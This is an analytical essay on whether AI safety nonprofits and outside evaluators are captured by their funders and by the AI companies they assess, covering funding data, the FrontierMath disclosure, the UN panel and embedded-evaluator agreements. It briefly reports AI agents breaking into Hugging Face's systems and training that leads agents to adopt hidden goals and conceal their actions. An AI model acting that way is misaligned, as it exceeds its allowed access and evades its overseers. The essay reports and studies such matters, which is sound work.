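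Disclosure (test D) is probably the easiest to fake, because publishing a list of donors takes little effort. The tobacco committee had "Tobacco Industry" in its name. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* names vehicle makers and oil companies such as ExxonMobil, and IIHS's *Member groups* lists its insurers, but these lists mostly show that the two bodies are not hiding anything obvious. An organisation reveals more when it publishes the amounts, the clauses that let a funder delay or edit a report, and a record of who asked for each redaction. Even full disclosure lets other people look for a funder's influence without removing it.

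Test E is the hardest to carry out, and the hardest to fake if the data are independent. A scheme can claim credit for progress that the whole industry was making anyway, as the chemical makers could when their emissions fell by nearly half. It can admit only companies that were already improving, or count training courses and written policies instead of accidents. If companies report their own accidents, they may report fewer without having fewer. A fair comparison needs similar companies outside the scheme and a measure of harm that neither the scheme nor its members control.

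### How much each piece of evidence should count

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence points towards or away from capture. It is the share of captured bodies that show a feature, divided by the share of other bodies that show it. A ratio above 1 points towards capture, a ratio below 1 points away from it, and a ratio of 1 means the feature isn't evidence either way.

The calculation is easiest with odds. If one body in five is captured, the odds of capture are 1 to 4, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The probability of capture is then the new odds divided by the new odds plus one.

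The following example uses assumed numbers throughout, because nobody has measured the real ones. Imagine 1,000 safety organisations, of which 200 are captured. An outsider knows nothing about one of them and so starts with a 20% chance that it is captured. The outsider then learns three things about it:

- It takes industry money. All captured bodies do, and so do 80% of the others, so the ratio is 1.25.
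- It had a funder that hid its role. This is true of 60% of captured bodies and 5% of the others, so the ratio is 12.
- It has published a finding that was costly to that funder. Only 10% of captured bodies have done this, compared with 50% of the others, so the ratio is 0.2.

The table shows how many of the 1,000 organisations still fit the description at each step.

| What the outsider knows | Captured bodies that fit | Other bodies that fit | Odds of capture | Chance of capture |
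|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 0.25 | 20% |
| It takes industry money | 200 | 640 | 0.31 | 24% |
| A funder hid its role | 120 | 32 | 3.75 | 79% |
| It published a costly finding | 12 | 16 | 0.75 | 43% |

Industry money barely changes the estimated chance that this organisation has been captured, because so many honest bodies take it too, but the hidden funder raises that chance a great deal. Publishing a finding against its funders' interests then lowers the chance to 43%, which is still about twice the starting estimate, so one such report would not be enough to clear the organisation.

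Publishing a costly finding is stronger evidence against capture than never publishing one is evidence for it. If 90% of captured bodies and 50% of the others have never published one, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, which would raise the chance of capture from 79% to 87%. The increase should be smaller for an organisation only a year old, since an honest one may have had nothing costly to report yet.

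An imitation of test A would also have much less effect. Suppose the organisation had criticised a minor fault, as 40% of captured bodies and 50% of the others would. The ratio is then 0.8, and the chance of capture falls only from 79% to 75%.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Together the three pieces of evidence multiply the odds of capture by 3, so someone who started at 5% would end at about 14%, and someone who started at 50% would end at 75%. Two careful people can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about the organisation. They would at least know that they disagree about how common capture is, which they could try to settle separately.

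### Signs that come together

Multiplying likelihood ratios is only safe if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose a company hides its role in an organisation by registering the website through a third party, paying through another charity and leaving its name off the reports. These are all parts of one plan to conceal the funder, and a company that did one would probably do the others. If they always occur together, and each has a ratio of 12, the odds of capture should be multiplied by 12 only once, which raises a 20% chance to 75%. Counting them as three separate signs would multiply the odds by 1,728 and make capture seem nearly certain.

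Many of the nine warning signs overlap. A funder that chooses the questions is likely to steer the organisation away from the most costly harm, so the third and sixth signs often have the same cause. An organisation that calls for more research before any rule is passed will usually oppose the rule too. The exclusion tests also overlap, since a body that no single company controls can more easily publish costly findings.

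The solution is to estimate the figures for each sign only among organisations that show the signs already counted. In the worked example, the figures for costly findings should describe organisations that take industry money and have had a hidden funder, because the outsider already knows both facts by that stage. Even the honest organisations in this group may publish fewer costly findings than the 50% assumed. People seldom have data this specific, so a rougher rule is to group signs that share a cause and count only the strongest in each group. This will sometimes understate the evidence, but that seems a smaller mistake than counting the same fact three times.

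### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The 60% figure for hidden funders is a guess, and the famous cases probably push any such guess too high. Reporters and lawyers exposed these organisations partly because someone had hidden something. A concealed grant makes a better news story than a publicly known one, and a lawsuit needs documents, a victim and a defendant with money. Organisations that an industry captured openly, or by funding people who already agreed with it, would rarely provide such material. If most captured organisations are of this kind, the absence of a secret funder is only weak evidence of independence.

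We can learn even less from the exposed cases about the second half of the ratio, how often honest bodies show the same signs. Suppose 20% of honest bodies have had a funder that hid its role, perhaps because of careless record-keeping or a donor who wanted privacy. The ratio for a hidden funder would then fall from 12 to 3. In the worked example, the chance of capture would be 48% instead of 79% after the hidden funder is counted, and 16% instead of 43% after the costly finding.

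The three better cases are a biased sample too. The oil spill commission wanted a model the oil industry could copy, so it had reason to choose a success. Much of the information about the Health Effects Institute's safeguards comes from the institute and its former president. Three examples can prove that a warning sign sometimes appears in a useful organisation, but not how often.

The best remedy is to choose the organisations before anyone knows how they turned out, and record the signs in all of them. The comparison of alcohol websites by Lim and colleagues comes fairly close. Its figures give a ratio of about 5 for leaving out fetal alcohol syndrome. But that ratio is for industry funding, and some industry-funded bodies may not be captured. The sample is also very small. No government site stressed scientific uncertainty, so the ratio for that sign would be infinite. If one government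 site had done so, the ratio would have been about 6.

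## Who pays for AI safety nonprofits

Most of the large donors to AI safety nonprofits made their money in technology, and several own or have owned shares in frontier AI companies. None of the older cases closely matches this. Cigarette makers funded the tobacco council to help sell cigarettes, whereas many of these donors give because they think AI could be extremely dangerous, even though some of them stand to lose money if the public comes to agree.

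### Where the money comes from

The largest established funder is Coefficient Giving, which also supports global health and farm animal welfare. Most of its money comes from a married couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, an increase of more than half. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that over $200 million of this came from other donors. By September 2026 Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion that year, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

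Coefficient's share of AI safety funding is harder to establish. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million, or 30 to 40% of all tracked funding. Elsewhere the article gives $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes, which is less than a twentieth of the true figure, so the article's figures are best treated as rough.

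| Funder | Money | Connection to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2025, all causes | Its main donors were early investors in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $150 million since 2019 | Its backer Jaan Tallinn led an Anthropic funding round in 2021 |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $198 million for reducing AI risk | Directs other people's money, so it varies by donor |
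| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged in 2025 for health and AI resilience | Received about a quarter of OpenAI's shares |
| Anthropic's seven founders | A pledge worth about $112 billion, all causes | Own the shares they have promised to give |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares, about $75 billion | Anthropic provides the shares |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | Some of the money comes from industry |

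The rows mix money already spent with promises, so they cannot be added up. The figures for Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund come from the newsletter, and those for the OpenAI Foundation date from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The Anthropic figures depend on the company's share price. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion.

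Government grant programmes are sometimes partly funded by industry or philanthropy. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the Alignment Project, a research programme of the UK AI Security Institute, combines contributions from government, industry and philanthropy. In the United States, the National Science Foundation ran a $10.9 million AI safety programme with Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy.

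AI companies also pay for outside research. OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for alignment research in 2023, and their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, has a grant fund.

Gifts from staff may soon be much larger than these programmes. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and when they donate shares, the company adds shares of its own. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good, and has long counted AI safety among them.

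### The projection of $40 billion a year

In September 2026 several outlets reported that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American giving. Stan (2026), in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, attributed the figure to Berger. But Berger was restating a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. In May, Ransohoff had estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounded up to $40 billion in an interview with Smith.

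Anthropic's listing met half of the condition. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. The amount given each year is much less certain because it depends on how fast donors spend. American private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, and at that rate annual giving would be $18.5 billion. Donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts that many employees will probably use, have no minimum payout.

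The projected $37 billion a year also covers every cause, not just AI safety. If only 5% of it went to AI safety, the field would still get about $1.9 billion a year, more than five times the newsletter's estimate of what Coefficient gave it over nine years.

### FrontierMath

The best-documented example of a hidden funder in AI involves Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by dozens of mathematicians, without saying that OpenAI was paying for the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support the same day, in a revised version of its paper.

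The following month an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was funding the project, but had not done so systematically or named the laboratory. Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the time of the o3 launch.

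OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train its models on them. Besiroglu called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors. Epoch would check OpenAI's scores with a separate set of problems that the company had not seen.

This meets the first warning sign, because a funder used a contract to hide its role from the people doing the work. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch made the benchmark easier for its models. But mathematicians who would have refused to help OpenAI never had the chance, and outsiders could not check a verbal promise.

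Epoch has since become much more open. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more and names the AI companies Epoch has worked for, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch now promises to disclose "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry" and says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. However, the list gives no amounts for company contracts and may leave out those under $30,000. Readers therefore cannot tell how much Epoch earned from two more FrontierMath projects OpenAI hired it for in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data.

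### Who could stop the money

Epoch's list also lets readers check the second warning sign. Coefficient and its predecessor gave Epoch about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026. All other donations with a stated amount add up to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient provided roughly 96% of the total for donations with stated amounts. Its share of Epoch's whole income must be lower, because the calculation leaves out company contracts and small gifts. Even so, Epoch would be in serious financial trouble if Coefficient stopped funding it.

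Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, seems to be in a similar position. Smith reports that Redwood received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. The following summer, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI chose Redwood as one of two outside organisations to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

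According to the newsletter, Redwood's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Accounting may explain part of the drop, though it looks like a funder pulling out. American charities generally record an unconditional grant in the year a donor promises it, even if the money arrives over several years, so a charity can report very high revenue one year and almost none the next. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and kept working by drawing on its reserves.

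There is no public example of Coefficient threatening to cut a grant over an unwelcome finding, but it could do so, and in that sense the warning sign is present. Staff who know this might avoid certain topics without being asked, as the patient groups that took money from opioid makers may have done.

### Who chooses the questions

The evidence on the third sign is mixed. About 93% of Coefficient's money for Epoch was general support, which Epoch can spend as it likes. The rest was for particular purposes, such as a public database of AI data centres. General support gives a funder little say over individual studies, but the funder still decides which organisations can afford to do research at all.

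Coefficient also helps to create new organisations. In a May 2026 job advertisement quoted in the newsletter, it described a shift to "strategy-driven creation of new grantees". The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, complained of having "effectively one big funder" after Coefficient declined a request for $1 million. The founder has an obvious grievance, and Coefficient may have been right to decline. But when a field has one dominant funder, questions that do not interest that funder will mostly go unstudied.

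University researchers faced similar complaints some years earlier, about money that came directly from companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies with cigarette makers. They found that more than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace, at four leading North American universities, had taken money from large technology companies. This established how common the money was before the current AI boom, but not that the funded researchers reached different conclusions from their colleagues. Barnes and Bero did show such a difference in reviews of passive smoking.

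*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing how influence works, mostly with examples from social media. In a large study of the 2020 American election, Meta worked with academics whose two leaders already had ties to the company. Every experimental design needed Meta's approval. The project's outside observer called this "independence by permission".

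They also found inconsistent standards of evidence. In that study, people who left Meta's platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The result had a p-value of 0.015, but correcting for the large number of tests raised it to 0.076, and the researchers treated it as not significant. Such corrections are good practice, but Meta's own earlier research on benefits to users' well-being had accepted any p-value below 0.1.

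Disclosure was poor as well. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its funding or fellowships, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 independent academic publications that acknowledged its money. The gap between these figures doesn't measure concealment, because one is a count of people and the other a count of papers. The individual cases they found of academics who did not declare industry funding are stronger evidence. They suspect that most of these researchers thought the money was irrelevant.

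### Donors who own shares in the companies

A donor who owns shares in an AI company can lose money when a nonprofit criticises it. Imagine a donor with $2 billion in Anthropic shares who gives a nonprofit $10 million a year. If the nonprofit publishes a report that lowers the share price by 1%, the donor loses $20 million, twice the value of the grant. (These numbers are invented, and few reports would move the price at all.)

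The common reply that donors have given up their stakes does not rule out a continuing interest in an AI company's value. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna said the couple had moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to Pollard. This answers the suspicion of greed, but the spokesperson did not name the nonprofit, and it may still own the shares. If it does, and the couple have a say in its grants, a fall in Anthropic's value would leave them less to give away. The same is true of Anthropic's founders, whose pledge means that charities would bear most of the loss. Any Meta shares that Moskovitz and Tuna still own also matter, since Meta is a frontier AI company too.

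Stan also points out that the money for independent scrutiny increasingly depends on what AI companies are worth. A fall in their share prices would shrink many donors' budgets at once, even if nobody decided to punish a critic. Having several donors gives a nonprofit little protection if all of them hold AI shares. Some nonprofits add to this risk themselves. Epoch, for example, invests part of its funds in AI and chip companies, arguing that it will then have more to spend when its work matters most.

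The direction in which these holdings would bias a nonprofit is harder to predict. A donor with Anthropic shares might want less alarm about AI in general but welcome alarm about OpenAI. The best evidence is therefore how nonprofits with Anthropic-linked donors treat Anthropic. Redwood's work on the OpenAI breach can't settle this, because OpenAI is Anthropic's rival.

SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their safety practices, is a better test. Its main funder is Tallinn, according to the newsletter. An Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and it publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, but it has lowered the company's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5, which is some evidence against capture. We would expect the top ranking from a biased rater, but equally from a fair one if Anthropic really is the most careful company.

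Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. The newsletter found no evidence that these ties had influenced Coefficient's grants.

### The argument from networks

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, who also led the 2025 paper, wrote about AI safety organisations in a blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). It examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside AI companies. Bak-Coleman mapped their funders and staff and repeatedly found that wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help to start evaluators, and staff move between all three.

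Page Hedley, the chief executive of Guidelight, for example, previously worked for OpenAI, Longview and a Georgetown research centre with effective altruist funding. Hedley also co-founded another research institute that effective altruist donors support.

Bak-Coleman then asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" between them and the evaluators. Most people would not call those evaluators independent. METR, one of the forum's members, judges conflicts of interest by whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less after learning of them. Bak-Coleman thinks the whole network might fail that test.

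This is a strong argument about public trust, but it is much weaker as evidence that anyone has changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman does not claim to have shown that. People who can evaluate frontier models are scarce, and many have worked at the companies that build them. Suppose 20% of evaluators are captured, and 90% of captured evaluators and 75% of honest ones employ former AI company staff. Learning that an evaluator employs such staff would raise the chance that it is captured from 20% to only about 23%.

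The oil comparison also leaves out why the donors give. The Rockefeller Family Fund, whose wealth came from Standard Oil, helped pay for journalism about what Exxon had known about climate change. In 2016 the fund announced it would sell its Exxon shares. Money made in an industry can pay for serious criticism of it, although the critics are easier to trust once the donor has sold its shares.

Bak-Coleman anticipated the objection that some donors had transferred their stakes, or that former employees had sold their shares or changed their minds, and replied that the structure matters more than the individuals. That goes too far, because an evaluator whose staff and donors have sold everything has less reason to protect a company.

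Another reply is that these donors fund organisations that oppose the companies. Tallinn has long supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of more capable AI. Stopping it would sharply reduce the value of Anthropic's shares, so his support is good evidence that his investments do not dictate every grant. It is weaker evidence that grantees are free to disagree with him, because he signed a public call for a pause himself in 2023.

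Selection, as Holman and Bruner describe it, doesn't require donors to give instructions, so it is less reassuring when defenders point out that nobody has found donors giving any.

### The UN scientific panel

The same dispute reached the United Nations in 2026. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, some of whom work for technology companies. CTV News gives the examples of Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as one of the panel's two co-chairs and as co-president of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. LawZero's first donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn.

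In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University criticised the first report of the UN Scientific Panel on AI. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, they noted that the report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and no declarations of members' interests. They said this was "not evidence of capture". The gap dates from the panel's founding, when, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure.

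*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), a Byline Times investigation published on 25 September, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. The acknowledgement is less damning than it may sound, because well-run committees ask their members about conflicts and then manage them. Kahl, who is critical of how governments handle Bengio's many roles, calls the panel a good example of this. The UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, such as having a member sit out certain discussions. But the UN has not published the declarations, so outsiders can't check whether the remedies were adequate.

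Four days before Ahmed's article, the panel had published a harsh assessment of the OpenAI breach. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises it as finding that basic cybersecurity had been neglected and that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. A panel that existed to protect investors in AI companies would be unlikely to publish this. The warning about training methods was general, and Anthropic also trains agents, so its investors had less to gain than they might have from criticism of OpenAI alone.

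The assessment does not rule out a different kind of influence. Many safety donors believe that AI could escape human control, and the panel warned of the same danger. Tucker and colleagues complained that the July report gave much less space to the harms of existing systems than to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matched the research agendas of some prominent members. They did not doubt the members' integrity. The members may have emphasised catastrophe because the evidence justifies it, or because the selection process favoured people who were already concerned about it. A published account of how the panel chose its topics would help readers judge which explanation is right.

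### Which disclosures would settle it

| Warning sign | Documented | Only inferred | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder hides its role | OpenAI hid its funding of FrontierMath until December 2024 | That other company money is hidden now | Company payments with amounts, and the name of the nonprofit that received the Moskovitz and Tuna shares |
| The funder can stop the money | Coefficient provides about 96% of Epoch's itemised donations | That anyone has softened a finding to keep a grant | Length of grants, termination clauses and reserves |
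| The funder chooses questions, people or wording | Coefficient earmarks some grants and helps to create grantees; Meta approved study designs | That donors' shares affect which topics get money | Reasons for large grants and refusals, and who sees drafts |

Donors should also publish a yearly list of their holdings in AI companies, which would show whether a donor who "transferred" a stake still controls it. For expert panels, Tucker and colleagues recommend itemised declarations like those of the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a searchable public database of its experts' interests. The British government has been less forthcoming. In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what interests the Alignment Project's advisers had declared. Bengio was one of the advisers, and LawZero had received a grant of up to £697,756 from the programme. The minister replied that the advisory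 board has no role in choosing grants, but did not say what its members had declared.

Disclosure would show who has a motive to influence a nonprofit. Researchers could test whether that motive has any effect by comparing what nonprofits with and without Anthropic-linked donors write about the same incidents at Anthropic and its rivals. The people classifying the text would not see the authors' names. The best time to start is before spring 2027, when Anthropic's staff can begin to give away most of their shares, so that researchers have a record of what each organisation said before the money arrived.

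## Outside evaluators that depend on AI companies for access

An outside evaluator can refuse all money from AI companies and still need their cooperation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety can buy any car and crash it, but nobody can buy a model that Anthropic or OpenAI uses only internally. Evaluators can examine such a model, and the records of how the company trained and monitored it, only if the company agrees.

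Until recently, most evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is not enough. It points out that a model can do serious damage inside a company long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring. Apollo believes that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach because it arose much earlier in development.

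In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside the companies. These evaluators can learn far more than other outsiders, but they have more to lose if a company ends the arrangement.

### How an unpaid evaluator can still be dependent

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their systems. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies. But several of those companies give it free use of their models, which it needs for research, engineering and evaluations. METR could pay for some of this, since its *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it could not buy access to unreleased models, because companies do not sell it.

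Evaluators who have seen confidential information also need the company's permission to publish it. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for information about unreleased models, its relationships with companies and its funding. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but they also mean that few people could notice if a company put pressure on an evaluator.

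An evaluator may also want the company to invite it back. Suppose it hopes to do ten more assessments there and believes that a harsh report would add 20 percentage points to the chance of losing them all. It can then see that a harsh report would mean two fewer assessments on average, even if the company never threatens anyone.

METR has acknowledged this kind of influence on its own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission. The companies could not block the report, but METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant, and tried not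 to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by the report's conclusions.

The design also let any company leave without METR telling the public. This could make a report misleading even if every sentence in it were true. If ten companies joined, three had serious problems, and two of those three withdrew, readers would see serious problems at one company in eight instead of three in ten.

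Friendships and shared offices can also be warning signs. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that by the same standard METR would probably have to decline to assess Anthropic. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

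### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in opening its offices to an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team of six "employee-like access". The team has company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to team members as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and legal advice. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

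Anthropic compares this to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. An important difference is that a bank cannot make its examiners leave. The comparison is also not entirely reassuring, since in Kwak's anecdote the official who told a bank executive "I'm one of you" worked for a bank regulator.

The company's other evaluators include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. They get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

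OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). Each has a separate, limited task.

| Evaluator | Access and scope | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
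| SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic | Less access than METR | More limited rights to publish than METR |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; whether models try to subvert human control | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions of the model from one very large training run | METR publishes independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
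| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal safety tests | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study of models' inner workings, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI's restrictions limit what the public can learn from these evaluators. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only about released models. The main reason to embed an evaluator is to examine what outsiders cannot test, and this rule keeps some of those findings from the public. An unredacted version of the results will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

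The other restriction covers what Apollo hears from OpenAI's employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Without that right, a reader could not tell whether an evaluator found nothing or was unable to report what it found.

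OpenAI also reviews and approves the Transluce staff who will work on site. This partly meets the third warning sign, a funder's influence over the people, even though Transluce is taking no payment beyond computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI may have reasonable grounds for screening them, such as security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The public could judge how OpenAI uses this power if Transluce reported how many people OpenAI had rejected and why. Transluce has already promised to publish what it asked to see and which of those requests OpenAI declined.

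One of OpenAI's principles for safety assessors is that the company should have time to act on a finding before the public sees it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But when the finding is about careless management, a delay mostly helps the company, which can announce an improvement first. A fixed deadline would limit the delay.

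### More access, and more redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was its first large assessment with deep access to Anthropic. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

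For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That is broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier, perhaps because the two sides had agreed the terms separately. The terms printed in a report may differ from those a company announced, so it is worth checking the report itself.

The redactions also show a drawback of deep access. An evaluator that tests only public models can publish everything, and sceptics can repeat its tests. Evaluators learn much more by reading a company's secret files, but the public must then take their conclusions partly on trust, so their independence matters more as their access improves.

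### Altman's September pledge

On 12 September, after Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme OpenAI announced in November fell far short of this.

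Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx pointed out that interviews help evaluators learn what they have missed. An employee with a serious concern may be unwilling to raise it if the company will know about the conversation.

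OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Transluce, which has strong reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is hard to reconcile with Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its promise under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger one. Mowshowitz still welcomed the programme because the evaluators are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which will show whether the pilot was a first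 step towards what Altman promised or a substitute for it.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of research organisations whose funders Bak-Coleman mapped, had tried to set terms before most of these agreements existed. On 18 September it published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. It asks for five things:

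1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are limited in time and protect only critical interests such as security and privacy.
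4. Companies do not retaliate for unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding survives such findings.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to meeting the fifth condition, but none of OpenAI's known terms do. Both companies use several evaluators, which meets at least part of the second condition.

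Accenture is the clearest problem under the first condition. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. In December 2025, it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it.

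If that partnership continues, Accenture has the kind of other business that the letter rules out. A damaging report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture's consultants recommend to clients. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate. Accenture is so large that it may not depend on Anthropic in that sense, but it still has business to lose. Since the Enron scandal, American law has barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, because of the same conflict of interest.

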